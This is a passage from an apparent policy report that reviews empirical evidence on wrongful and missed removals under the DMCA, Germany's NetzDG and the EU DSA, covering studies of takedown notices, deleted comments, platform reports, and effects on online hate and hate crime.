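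The creator could object by paying 2 tokens for a counter-notice, but a computer ignored three out of four. If the counter-notice got through, it could cost the provider 1 token and let the provider reconsider. A creator who accepted a takedown ended the round with 6 tokens. One who objected ended with 8 if the provider restored the material and 4 otherwise, so the average was at most

0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 tokens.

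A creator interested only in money would therefore never object, even to an obvious mistake.

Everyone played 15 rounds under these rules. Then 72 students continued as before, while the other 76 played with an external dispute body. A creator whose counter-notice had failed could pay 5 tokens to complain to this body, which the experimenters programmed to always decide correctly. If the creator won, the provider had to reverse its decision and pay the creator 8 tokens, which refunded the fees for the complaint and the counter-notice and left 1 token over.

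A creator who challenged a takedown and won ended the round with 11 tokens, while one who lost ended with −1. If q is the creator's probability of winning, and the provider never backs down voluntarily, a challenge pays when

11q − (1 − q) > 6, or equivalently, when q > 7/12.

Creators therefore had to be more than about 58 percent sure they were right, which discouraged guessing. The table below compares the two groups over the last 15 rounds.

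| Outcome | Without dispute body | With dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions that wrongly took material down | 30% | 19% |
| First decisions that wrongly kept material up | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators challenged | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

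Without the dispute body, students acting as providers learned to remove too much. Their error rate rose from 28 percent in the first 15 rounds to 42 percent in the last 15, and the share of errors that were wrongful takedowns also rose. With the dispute body, providers made fewer wrongful takedowns but left more unlawful material up. Their first decisions were right about 63 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Providers improved on easy mazes, from 61 to 74 percent correct, but not on difficult ones.

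Most of the 17-point gain in correct final outcomes therefore came from the dispute body's rulings. Creators complained in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 times. The gain is smaller when the students who later used the dispute body are compared with themselves in their first 15 rounds. They had already reached the correct outcome 70 percent of the time in those rounds, so they improved by only 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Fiala and Husovec suggest that this comparison understates the benefit, because providers without a dispute body made more mistakes as they gained experience.

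The increase in under-removal shows the risk of setting the charge too high. A wrongful takedown could now cost the provider 8 tokens, compared with about 5 for wrongly keeping material up. Fiala and Husovec recommend calibrating such charges carefully, because a provider that fears them too much will leave unlawful material online.

Unlike the simulated body, the DSA's out-of-court dispute bodies can make mistakes and cannot bind platforms. In the experiment, a provider that obeyed a ruling also faced no further legal risk, and a successful complaint reversed all the damage. Fiala and Husovec acknowledge that news coverage may lose its earning potential if a platform does not restore it promptly. A business whose AI service was offline during a dispute would face the same problem, because restoring the service would not make up for the time it was unavailable.

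## Expert re-examination of notices and deleted posts

Lawyers and law students have estimated how many bad complaints hosts receive by reading samples of copyright notices and judging whether each complaint looked sound. Legal experts in Germany, France and Sweden have similarly reviewed comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube. The reviewers usually had only the notice or the comment, without an account from either side.

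### Reading a sample of 108 million requests

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the most detailed work on American notices. It was written by two lawyers at the University of California, Berkeley, and a researcher at Columbia University's American Assembly. It reports on three studies, one that used confidential interviews and surveys and two that examined notices.

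For the first study, the researchers questioned nearly three dozen online companies and senders of notices. Most of the companies received few notices and had staff read them. Others received large numbers of notices generated by software and processed them automatically. Some had gone beyond what the law requires, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners take material down themselves.

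Companies generally told the researchers that they removed material when unsure, because they feared very large damages if they lost a copyright case. Some hesitated to encourage counter-notices even when a customer seemed to be right, since this might create legal risk for both the company and the customer. These accounts fit the theory of the removal threshold. But companies that read their notices could also refuse them, and some had published rejection rates above 50 percent. A compute provider that received only a few complaints could also review them by hand, so its position would be closer to that of these companies than to Google's.

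For the second study, the researchers used Lumen, a public archive to which some companies send copies of the takedown notices they receive. They obtained 288,675 notices from May to October 2013. A single notice can list hundreds of links, so they counted each claim of infringement as a separate request, for a total of more than 108 million. They then read a random sample of 1,826 requests.

Of the 108 million requests, 99.8 percent were to remove a link from Google's web search results. Search engines get their immunity from a neighboring part of section 512, which does not oblige them to tell a website's owner about a removal. The page stays online but becomes harder to find. The sample is therefore good evidence about Google's search engine but weak evidence about companies that host material. Google does not give Lumen the notices it receives for YouTube.

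Specialist firms or trade associations sent 91.8 percent of the sampled requests on behalf of copyright owners, and software appeared to have generated all of them. More than two thirds targeted torrent sites or file search sites, which people often use to find pirated copies.

Trained law students compared the work named in each request with the material at the link. They used a written handbook to assess whether the request met the DMCA's formal requirements, whether the material matched the work, and whether the complaint concerned copyright. They also looked for signs of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting and teaching. The researchers checked the students' work for accuracy and consistency.

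In 26 percent of cases the students could not examine the material because the page was gone or the material had already been taken down. They then assumed the request was valid unless something else was wrong with it. Google had also withheld some of the requests it rejected. The researchers therefore thought they had probably undercounted the problems.

They classed 28.4 percent of the requests as questionable. The table below lists the main problems they found, and some requests had more than one.

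| Problem | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Hard to tell which material the sender meant | 10.6% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% |
| Copyrighted work not identified | 4.6% |
| Material clearly did not match the work | 4.2% |
| Complaint about something other than copyright | 2.3% |

The reviewers called a request "questionable" if they saw a reason for a person to look at it more closely, so a questionable request was not necessarily wrong. They flagged, for instance, requests aimed at remixes, cover versions, ringtones and similar material that might be fair use, without doing a full legal analysis.

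In the largest category, the link usually led to a page of search results or a long list of files, so nobody could be sure which item the sender objected to. Most requests targeted sites full of pirated files, so many of these badly drafted requests may have concerned real infringement. But when Google drops a link to a long list, any lawful files on that list also become harder to find.

The 4.2 percent of requests that named one work and pointed to another are the clearest mistakes in the sample. Many seem to have come from software that matched a few common words. A request to protect recordings by the singer Usher pointed to a film called *The House of Usher*, and one for the television series *Girls* pointed to an episode of *New Girl*. A request on behalf of Microsoft pointed to the 397th page of a site's search results, which listed no Microsoft products.

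These mistakes did not always target lawful material. A firm working for Paramount named *An Officer and a Gentleman* but linked to *Anchorman*, which is also a Paramount film. The file of *New Girl* may well have been pirated, though the sender had no authority to complain about it. The 4.2 percent figure therefore measures misidentification, and the share of requests aimed at lawful material could be lower or higher.

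Applied to all 108 million requests, 4.2 percent comes to about 4.5 million. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, but they use a margin of error that suits a share near 50 percent. For a share this small, the usual formula gives

1.96 × √(0.042 × 0.958 / 1,826) ≈ 0.9 percentage points,

which narrows the range to between about 3.5 and 5.5 million.

Other errors did little harm. MarkMonitor, a firm that sends notices for large copyright owners, made more than 57,000 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. These requests show that some senders did not check their lists, but removing links to closed sites could not suppress anyone's speech.

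### Image Search and one determined sender

The third study covered Google Image Search, which received about 33,000 requests in the same six months. The researchers read a random sample of 1,732 and classed 70.2 percent as questionable.

One person in Sweden, whom the researchers give the pseudonym Ella Miller, sent 52.9 percent of the requests in the sample. Most of them concerned forum and blog posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. A few concerned professional portraits of her, for which the photographer would normally hold the copyright. The researchers judged that none of her requests was a genuine copyright complaint. She made nearly a million requests across Google's services in six months, most of them outside the DMCA process.

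Without her, the questionable share of the Image Search sample falls to 36.8 percent. Individuals and small businesses sent most of the remaining requests, and 15.1 percent of these raised issues other than copyright. Some people wanted photographs of themselves removed for privacy, and some companies objected to product photographs on the site of an apparent competitor. A French theme park wanted an image taken down because it no longer matched the park's branding.

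Another 11.6 percent involved possible fair use, and over half of them targeted news sites. In 6.1 percent, the sender appeared in the photograph but may not have owned the copyright.

These requests were far fewer than those sent to Google's main search engine, but they posed a greater threat to lawful speech. Excluding Miller, about 40 percent targeted social media, personal websites or blogs, compared with less than 1 percent in the main sample. An unweighted error rate counts a mistaken request the same whether it targets a news article or the 397th page of a file search.

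### How many questionable requests succeeded

A bad request causes over-removal only if the company grants it. Google told the researchers that it had removed 58.8 percent of the links in the Image Search requests, so it rejected 41.2 percent. If those rates apply to the sample, Google cannot have rejected all of Miller's requests, because she sent 52.9 percent of the total. Even if every request that Google rejected was hers, it must have granted

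52.9 − 41.2 = 11.7 percent of all requests

on the strength of complaints that had nothing to do with copyright. That is more than a fifth of her requests. Some of the posts may have been defamatory, but the DMCA did not require Google to remove links to them.

Only 29.8 percent of requests in the Image Search sample raised no questions, while Google's removal rate was 58.8 percent. Even if Google granted every one of those requests, the other 29 percentage points must have come from questionable ones, so at least about half of its removals followed a request that deserved a closer look.

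Google granted a far higher share of the requests it received overall, reporting a compliance rate of 97.5 percent, according to Urban and colleagues. This does not mean that 97.5 percent of the requests were valid. If that rate also held for the main sample, Google must have granted at least nine in ten of the questionable requests. Its reviewers were evidently more skeptical of the Image Search requests, perhaps because individuals had written most of them. Several companies interviewed said they gave notices from individuals extra scrutiny.

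### Why other studies found different rates

Urban and Laura Quilter had done a similar review in 2006, reading all 876 notices that Lumen, then called Chilling Effects, had received between January 2002 and August 2005. According to a summary by Urban and colleagues, 31 percent of the notices raised serious questions about the copyright claim, and nearly 10 percent failed to meet the DMCA's formal requirements.

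The 31 percent in 2006 and the 28.4 percent in 2016 measure different things. The earlier figure covers doubts about the claim itself, such as possible fair use or material that copyright barely protects. More than half of the later figure consists of requests that did not properly identify the work or the material. The closest equivalents to the earlier category are possible fair use and complaints about something other than copyright, which together affected at most 9.6 percent of the requests in the later sample.

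The senders had also changed. In the earlier study, copyright owners or their own lawyers had sent 98.5 percent of the search engine notices, and the film and music industries accounted for only 3 percent. By 2013, the music industry alone accounted for 44 percent of requests. Its software mostly searched for copies on pirate sites, where fair use seldom arises but a careless match can easily produce the wrong link.

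Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018), in *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement*, used Lumen data from the same six months of 2013 but looked only at links to websites with Israeli addresses. They read 9,890 requests to Google Search and found that 66 percent did not concern copyright. Most requests were about content that the sender considered inaccurate, defamatory or misleading. Of the copyright requests, 87 percent concerned software, and Microsoft was the most active sender.

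Only about 10 percent of the removals were questionable, and Google had probably removed links to lawful material in around 5 percent of the whole sample. These low figures fit the 66 percent only if Google rejected most of the complaints that were unrelated to copyright, or if the researchers assessed removals only among the copyright requests. The study also found the opposite failure, with the infringing material still available on the page in 85 percent of cases after Google had removed the link.

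The choice of Israeli addresses probably explains much of the gap between 66 percent and the 2.3 percent of non-copyright complaints in the worldwide sample. That choice would have excluded most of the international pirate sites that attracted software-generated notices, so disputes between individuals made up a larger share of the rest. In a small national sample, a few persistent senders can also have a large effect, as Miller did in Image Search.

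The four reviews compare as follows.

| Review | Material | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and Quilter | 876 notices, mostly written individually | 2002–2005 | 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim |
| Urban and colleagues, main sample | 1,826 requests, nearly all to Google Web Search | 2013 | 28.4% questionable; 4.2% pointed to the wrong material |
| Urban and colleagues, Image Search | 1,732 requests | 2013 | 70.2% questionable; 36.8% without one sender |
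| Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren | 9,890 requests about Israeli websites | 2013 | 66% not about copyright; about 10% of removals questionable |

Each of these percentages depends on who was sending notices to one kind of service at the time, so none is a general error rate for the DMCA. A figure for compute providers would likewise depend on who complained about AI workloads and why.

The archive has since grown much larger, and by August 2015 Lumen held more than 3 million notices covering over 900 million links. These totals measure how heavily copyright owners use the system, but someone has to read the requests to learn how many are valid. The reviews in the table all rely on notices from 2013 or earlier, so they cannot show whether the software that finds infringing copies has become more accurate since then.

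### What the critics said

The 2016 report attracted wide press coverage, some of it careless. Several news outlets reported that the researchers had reviewed more than 100 million requests, when they had read fewer than 4,000. One outlet described incorrect takedowns as frequent, treating "questionable" as if it meant "wrong".

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, Madigan and Hartline (2016) of George Mason University objected that the report recommended changes to the law for every kind of service, although the notices it examined came almost entirely from one search engine. The recommendations included making senders swear under penalty of perjury that their claims were accurate and ending the wait before a host restores material. Urban and colleagues had themselves warned that their data did not represent all notices. Their interviews covered hosting companies,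 but interviews cannot supply an error rate, so the criticism is persuasive.

Madigan and Hartline also argued that the questionable requests were less doubtful than the label implied. They pointed out that remixes and cover versions are not automatically fair use, and that Google could hardly have complied with 97.5 percent of requests if it could not find the material. The compliance rate is a reasonable answer to the complaint that links were hard to trace. It does not show that the material infringed copyright, because Google can remove a link without knowing which file on the page the sender meant.

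Their complaint about sample size is weaker. A random sample of 1,826 can describe 108 million requests quite precisely, just as opinion polls of similar size describe whole countries. They also suspected that the researchers had picked notices because they were interesting, but the main sample was drawn at random from the whole set, and the researchers analyzed the Image Search requests separately.

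A second criticism concerned the study's funding. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright*, a post on the university's copyright site, pointed out that Google had helped pay for the research and had funded other projects by the same researchers. The study disclosed Google's gift and the Sloan Foundation's support, and stated that neither funder had directed the work or seen the results before publication. The post accepted this but argued that the researchers' legal views matched Google's interests.

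Funding is most likely to affect the results where reviewers have to use judgment, as with fair use, and least likely where a notice names one film and links to another. The researchers offered their coded data to anyone who asked, so a skeptic could check those judgments, although many of the links had died.

Nova Southeastern University also argued that the researchers should have drawn a new Image Search sample when they saw that one person dominated it. That would have made the result less accurate, since she dominated the sample only because she had sent so many requests. Reporting the figures with and without her was the better solution. The post was right, however, that the researchers had not interviewed anyone whose material was the target of a notice, or any of the small senders they found so error-prone. The report's account of how difficult it is to send counter-notices therefore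 comes mainly from the companies.

Both critiques faulted the report for paying little attention to piracy that continues after takedowns. A copyright owner may have to report the same film again each time someone uploads it. This criticism fairly describes the report's limits, but it has no bearing on whether the requests in the sample were accurate.

Urban and colleagues published a revised version in March 2017, with two new appendices and minor corrections. They still concluded that a surprisingly high percentage of notices were of questionable validity. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a peer-reviewed article published the same year, put the questionable share of Web Search notices at 31 percent instead of 28.4 percent. The 2006 figure was also 31 percent, but for a different set of problems. The article also acknowledged that the data tended to support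 large copyright owners' claim that they focus on large-scale infringement. Peer review lends some support to the methods, but the notices still came almost entirely from Google.

### Deleted comments in Germany

NetzDG gave researchers no archive like Lumen, so The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) used a Danish-designed method to record comments before they disappeared. It followed 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to politicians and news media, 20 each in Germany, France and Sweden. For two weeks in each country in June and July 2023, software collected the comments under recent posts every eight to ten minutes. By comparing these copies, the team found that 43,497 of about 1.28 million comments had disappeared.

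Legal experts from each country wrote guidelines on its speech offenses and judged random samples of the deleted comments. Native speakers then sorted the comments judged lawful into categories such as spam, insults and ordinary opinion. The experts had to apply criminal law to short texts and could not investigate the facts or the commenter's intent, so borderline cases were uncertain. The results differed widely between platforms and countries.

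| Country and platform | Comments deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

On average, more than 56 percent of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion. One German commenter denied there was a climate crisis, and a Swedish woman described giving birth without proper pain relief. The Future of Free Speech suggests that platforms may have removed too much in Germany to avoid fines under NetzDG, which could explain why an especially high share of the comments deleted there were lawful.

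The data cannot establish that, because nobody outside the platforms could tell who had deleted a comment. The commenter may have deleted it because of a typo or a change of mind. The politician or newspaper that ran the page may have deleted it because they disliked it. Facebook or YouTube may have removed it under rules stricter than the law, or as spam, which the study counts as lawful. NetzDG threatened platforms with fines, but not page owners or people who deleted their own comments.

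The Future of Free Speech suggests that platforms played a large part, citing reports in which Meta said that it had itself found between 88.8 and 94.8 percent of the content it acted on. But those percentages cover only Meta's own actions, so they do not show how many comments page owners or authors deleted. They also fit poorly with the NetzDG explanation, since the law's deadlines started when a user complained.

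The pattern of deletions gives further reason for doubt. The same German law applied to both platforms, yet comments were deleted from the YouTube channels about 20 times as often as from the Facebook pages. On Facebook, the deletion rate was twice as high in France as in Germany. NetzDG did not cover Denmark, but an earlier study there, which used much the same method on five Facebook media pages, found that 98.9 percent of the deleted comments were lawful, the same share as on German YouTube.

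Differences in law and news also affect the comparison. French law criminalizes defamation of several groups, including members of parliament and the judiciary, so French experts had more offenses to look for. Collection in France also coincided with the first days of rioting after a police officer killed a 17-year-old, and many of the deleted French comments concerned those events. In a country where people post fewer unlawful comments, a larger share of the deleted comments will be lawful, even if moderators are equally careful everywhere.

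The method probably also missed some of the worst material, because a filter could remove a comment immediately or within a few minutes, before the software made its first copy. If filters mostly catch flagrant cases, the share of deleted comments that were lawful was lower than the table shows.

The Future of Free Speech concludes that removing lawful comments may be a bigger problem than leaving unlawful ones up. This is plausible by count, since about 1.23 million comments stayed online and roughly one in 30 would have to be unlawful to match the number of lawful comments that disappeared. But the experts did not read the comments that stayed up, and the lawful comments that disappeared include advertisements for love spells and an unknown number that their authors withdrew.

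## Platform reports, public databases and before-and-after comparisons

The six-monthly reports that NetzDG required give totals for complaints and removals, but do not include the posts. Unlike the study of deleted German comments, they cover only removals by the network itself.

### Complaints and removals in Germany

The first reports covered January to June 2018. The table gives the main figures from *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes*, the German federal government's April 2021 reply to questions from the Free Democrats in parliament. Twitter and Change.org counted complaints, while the other platforms counted reported items.

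| Network | Reported | Removed or blocked | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |
| Google+ | 2,769 | 1,277 | 46.1% |
| Change.org | 1,257 | 332 | 26.4% |

All five networks kept more than half of the reported material online, although critics had feared they would delete whatever anyone reported. SoundCloud, a much smaller music-sharing site, came closer to that fear, removing material after 103 of the 106 complaints it received in 2018 and after all 84 in the first half of 2020. With so few complaints, nearly all of them may have been valid.

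A removal rate sets only a loose upper limit on over-removal. Twitter acted on 10.8 percent of complaints, so at most 10.8 percent led to a wrongful removal, but that could include all 28,645 removals. A better estimate would require the share of complaints that were valid, which the reports do not give. If only 5 percent were valid, at least 5.8 percent of complaints led to a wrongful removal, which is more than half of all removals. If 20 percent were valid, Twitter left up unlawful material in at least 9.2 percent of complaints, and under-removal was more common than over-removal.

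Removal rates also depend heavily on who complains. *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018), a study for the think tank CEPS, describes a European Commission exercise in which two accredited German organizations reported just over 200 items to Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which removed all of them. A few months later, the companies removed between 11 and 27 percent of what NetzDG complainants reported. The accredited organizations probably chose clearer cases, although the companies may also have trusted them more.

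Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann (2018), in *NetzDG-Berichte*, calculated that YouTube made 93 percent of its removals within 24 hours and Twitter 98 percent, even though the law allowed a week for anything not manifestly unlawful. This could mean that the deadline rushed reviewers, or that most of the removed posts were easy cases. Gollatz and colleagues warn that changes over time would be just as ambiguous. A rise in removals in the next report could mean that people were posting more hate speech, that they were complaining more often, or that the company had become better at finding violations.

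### Company rules and a hidden form

Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, explains that reviewers at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter checked posts against the company's community guidelines before they considered German law. If a post broke the guidelines, the company removed it worldwide. Reviewers compared a post with the Criminal Code only if it passed this first check and a user had complained about it under NetzDG. They could then block it in Germany alone. Guidelines take less work to apply than criminal law, and one decision covers every country.

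This order of review makes the stated grounds for removal hard to interpret. A post that broke the guidelines counts as a removal under company rules whether or not it was also illegal in Germany. YouTube published figures for removals under its own rules and under German law from the start, and the government's reply gives the totals for three years.

| Period | Items reported | Removal rate | Removed on legal grounds | Legal share of removals |
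|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2018 | 214,827 | 27.1% | 16,176 | 27.7% |
| Jul–Dec 2018 | 250,957 | 21.8% | 12,922 | 23.6% |
| Jan–Jun 2019 | 304,425 | 23.4% | 12,449 | 17.5% |
| Jul–Dec 2019 | 277,478 | 25.9% | 3,751 | 5.2% |
| Jan–Jun 2020 | 388,824 | 23.4% | 3,466 | 3.8% |
| Jul–Dec 2020 | 323,792 | 22.7% | 1,865 | 2.5% |

YouTube's overall removal rate changed little, while removals on legal grounds fell by almost 90%. Heldt warned in 2019 that networks might broaden their guidelines to cover several countries' definitions of hate speech, and so restrict more than any single country required. YouTube's figures are what one would expect if it had done that, but they could also reflect a change in what people reported or in how reviewers classified it. If the guidelines did expand because of NetzDG, the law's influence grew even though fewer removals were attributed to it.

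Facebook first published such a breakdown for the second half of 2020. It attributed 154 of its 1,276 removals (12.1 percent) to NetzDG, and Instagram attributed 141 of 884 (16 percent). Twitter and TikTok gave no breakdown. The government proposed an amendment that would require every network to report which step of the review had led to a removal.

Facebook received far fewer complaints than YouTube or Twitter, although it had more users. Heldt traces the difference to the complaint form. YouTube and Twitter added a NetzDG option to the menu beside each post. Facebook put its form behind a separate link, next to the company's legal details, and the ordinary button for reporting a post did not mention it. The form also warned that false statements could be punishable by law, a rule that Heldt says does not apply to statements made to a private company.

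Facebook's 21.2 percent therefore comes from a small and unusual group of complaints. The company also had the staff to examine them closely. According to Echikson and Knodt, 65 people worked on NetzDG complaints, about one for every 26 items reported in six months, and the company consulted outside lawyers 54 times. Over the same period it blocked 74 items in Germany for incitement to hatred, while removing about six million items worldwide under its own hate speech rules.

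The hidden form may also help to explain Facebook's fine. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) reports that Facebook was fined €5 million for a faulty compliance report, whereas The Future of Free Speech blamed the form. Both explanations can be true, because a report based on a form that few people find will leave out many complaints. As of September 2021, Facebook's was the only NetzDG fine that had taken legal effect. In 2022 the Federal Office of Justice fined Telegram €5.125 million for having no proper reporting channel and no legal agent in Germany, according to a source cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026).

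Neither fine was for leaving a particular post online, so L in the removal threshold was probably far below the €50 million maximum. That may be one reason networks rejected so many complaints.

### Competing evaluations

Echikson and Knodt found little evidence of over-blocking, the usual German term for over-removal. They relied mainly on the low removal rates and the absence of news stories about wrongful removals. Such stories had appeared in the first days of January 2018, when Twitter suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking a far-right politician's post, but Echikson and Knodt knew of no more in the following months. The lack of stories is weak evidence, because a magazine can attract publicity that an ordinary user cannot. Echikson and Knodt also interviewed regulators, companies and activists, but did not review removed posts. The Counter Extremism Project, which wants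 platforms to remove more, supported the study, and Knodt worked on the group's behalf.

The Ministry of Justice commissioned its own evaluation from Martin Eifert, a law professor. As the Free Democrats quoted it in their questions, Eifert's report called the belief in systematic over-blocking "mere speculation" without a comprehensive review of the content. The government's report of September 2020 went further and found no indications of over-blocking.

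The government's main test was whether networks had approved complaints more or less automatically. It concluded that they had not, because they had left most reported posts up. It described over-blocking as an unintended side effect of the threat of fines, and argued that removing a lawful post under company rules did not automatically count as over-blocking. Yet the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*, a description of a research project, notes that the government also acknowledged in its report that it lacked data for judging the quality of the networks' decisions. Without that data, the government could rule out indiscriminate deletion, but it could not rule out that networks often made mistakes.

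*Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, a March 2021 study by Liesching, Funke and colleagues, reached a different conclusion. According to the Free Democrats' summary, it found indications that over-blocking had occurred. The study had no public or private sponsor. The researchers set criteria for over-blocking based on the content removed, then applied them to earlier studies, official monitoring reports and the networks' own figures. Such criteria are a more suitable test than a low removal rate, but the networks' figures did not include the removed posts, so the study could not calculate an error rate.

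Liesching and colleagues also concluded that NetzDG had no significant direct effect, because networks removed far more content under their own rules than under the law. In the team's survey, the networks also attributed the rise in deletions to company rules, and Twitter denied that the law had increased its deletions. Echikson and Knodt suspected that companies preferred to cite their own rules because doing so reduced their exposure to fines, which may have influenced the survey answers. The government replied that NetzDG's deadlines and reporting duties still applied whenever a NetzDG complaint had prompted the removal.

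Much of this disagreement is about whether removing a lawful post under company rules counts as over-blocking. German courts were divided on a closely related question. In August and September 2018, courts in Munich and Offenburg ruled that Facebook could not delete posts that were legal in Germany. Courts in Dresden and Frankfurt ruled that it could enforce its hate speech rules even against some lawful posts. These cases show that wrongful removal carried some legal risk in Germany.

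### Effects on hateful posts

Removal counts cannot show what would have happened without the law. Economists have tried to estimate this with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much an affected group changed after the law took effect, then subtract the change in a similar group that the law affected less or not at all.

Andres and Slivko compared 602 German Twitter users who followed the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) with 735 users outside Germany, most of them in Austria, who followed Austria's far-right Freedom Party. They collected about 160,000 of these users' tweets on migration and religion from July 2016 to June 2019, covering the 18 months before and after NetzDG took full effect. They used Google's Perspective software to score each tweet from 0 to 100 for several kinds of hostility.

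One of these scores measures attacks on people's identity, such as their religion or origin. The German average fell from 59.9 to 57.4 after the law, while the Austrian average rose from 52.8 to 58.6. The raw difference-in-differences is

(57.4 − 59.9) − (58.6 − 52.8) = −8.3 points.

Most of this gap comes from the increase in Austria. After Andres and Slivko accounted for differences between individual users, general trends, elections and terrorist attacks, the estimated effect shrank to −2.6 points, or about 5 percent of the average score. Severe toxicity fell by 1.9 points, or 6 percent, and threats did not change significantly. The number of tweets that scored above 80 for identity attacks fell by 11 percent, or one fewer per user every three months. Andres and Slivko also repeated the analysis as if the law had begun a year earlier and found no effect, as expected if the law caused the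 decline.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, instead compared groups within the German-language discussion, using 277,135 tweets that contained the German word for refugee. Users whose earlier tweets had been in the most toxic quarter became 19 percent less toxic relative to other users, and AfD followers became about 5 percent less toxic.

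The 19 percent figure is probably too high. The economists selected these users because their tweets had scored high before the law, and some may have been going through an unusually angry period, in which case their scores would have fallen anyway. Comparing AfD followers with other users avoids this problem, and the resulting 5 percent effect is close to what Andres and Slivko found with a different comparison group. But AfD followers' tweets became more toxic again in early 2019, which Jiménez Durán and colleagues link to the trial of a refugee for the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl.

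The targets of hate speech may find a small effect hard to notice. In Griffin's *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech*, groups representing affected communities reported that NetzDG had done little to reduce the amount or visibility of hate speech. Griffin points out that the law depended on individual complaints, while much hate speech circulates among people who agree with it and will not report it.

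### What happened to lawful speech

Both Twitter studies measure toxicity, not illegality. Perspective's toxicity score roughly estimates the share of readers who would find a comment rude or disrespectful. Jiménez Durán and colleagues give the example "I don't like refugees", a lawful opinion that scores 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about average for the tweets in their sample. A fall in the average could mean that people posted less illegal content, or that they expressed lawful opinions more politely.

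Andres and Slivko think users mostly censored themselves. If deletions had caused the change, the most hateful tweets should have disappeared first, but the clearest decline was in each user's median score. The timing also fits self-censorship, because hostility fell during 2018 and Twitter's reported removals did not increase until 2019. They also cite a 2020 field experiment in which Twitter deleted only 3.5 percent of the hateful tweets that the researcher had reported and 2.1 percent of those that nobody had. Jiménez Durán and colleagues, however, consider it impossible to separate the effects of deletion, deterrence and the tendency of toxic posts to provoke more toxic posts.

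If self-censorship was the main cause, removal counts miss much of the law's effect. No report shows when a user rewrites an insult as a criticism, which may improve the discussion, or abandons a lawful criticism, which is a loss. Both studies also used only tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them, so they cannot measure over-removal.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people did not retreat from public debate. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that toxic users and AfD followers posted more about refugees after the law. They also compared visits to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube with visits to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, in Germany and 35 other countries. The four social networks had about 8 percent more users in Germany than the comparison predicted. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons of tweets, because people visit Amazon and Netflix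 for very different reasons than they visit social networks. The total number of users could also have risen even if the law silenced a minority.

### Effects on hate crime

Jiménez Durán and colleagues then asked whether the law had reduced violence and vandalism against refugees. They compared 4,466 German municipalities using records of 10,080 incidents, most of them damage to refugees' homes. Places with many AfD followers on Facebook had presumably seen more anti-refugee posts, so the law should have affected them most. For each additional standard deviation in AfD followers per resident, incidents fell by 1 percent relative to other places. Before the law, incident trends had been similar in municipalities with many followers and those with few.

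The economists separately compared Germany as a whole with a weighted average of other countries, chosen from a pool of 21 to match Germany's earlier hate crime figures. They estimated about 250 fewer hate crimes a year. This figure is less certain because countries record hate crimes differently and the economists had to fill some gaps in the data.

The law seems to have worked partly by making attacks harder to organize. Its effect was twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one, and surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes toward refugees. If it did work this way, the benefit came from disrupting a fairly small number of conversations, and it does not show that every removal helped.

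These results are a reason to take under-removal seriously, since hateful posts that stay up may contribute to violence, but they do not establish that the law did more good than harm. Jiménez Durán and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would have to include any damage to free speech, which is harder to measure. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, accept that removing posts may distort online discussion and suggest using language models to soften hateful wording instead.

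### The DSA Transparency Database

The DSA requires online platforms, except small firms, to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in the European Commission's public database, whereas NetzDG required only totals. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains that this duty covers decisions that only reduce a post's visibility. A platform that fails to file risks investigation and penalties, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024).

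Each record includes the facts, the legal or contractual ground, and the platform's name. Separate fields show whether software detected the material and whether software made the decision. The platform must also choose a type of violation from a fixed list and leave out personal data.

According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), platforms take the vast majority of moderation actions on their own initiative rather than in response to complaints. The database is therefore quite different from the NetzDG reports, which counted only responses to complaints. It also can't be used to calculate a removal rate, because it doesn't record the posts that a platform reviewed and left up.

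The database could still help to identify over-removal if it showed which removed posts were lawful. It has a field for whether the content was illegal, but platforms seldom enter "no". *Record Sufficiency* (November 2026) examined 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms, and found "no" in only five. A sample with one statement per platform cannot give a rate for the whole database, but it shows that platforms often leave the legal question unanswered when they remove content under their own rules.

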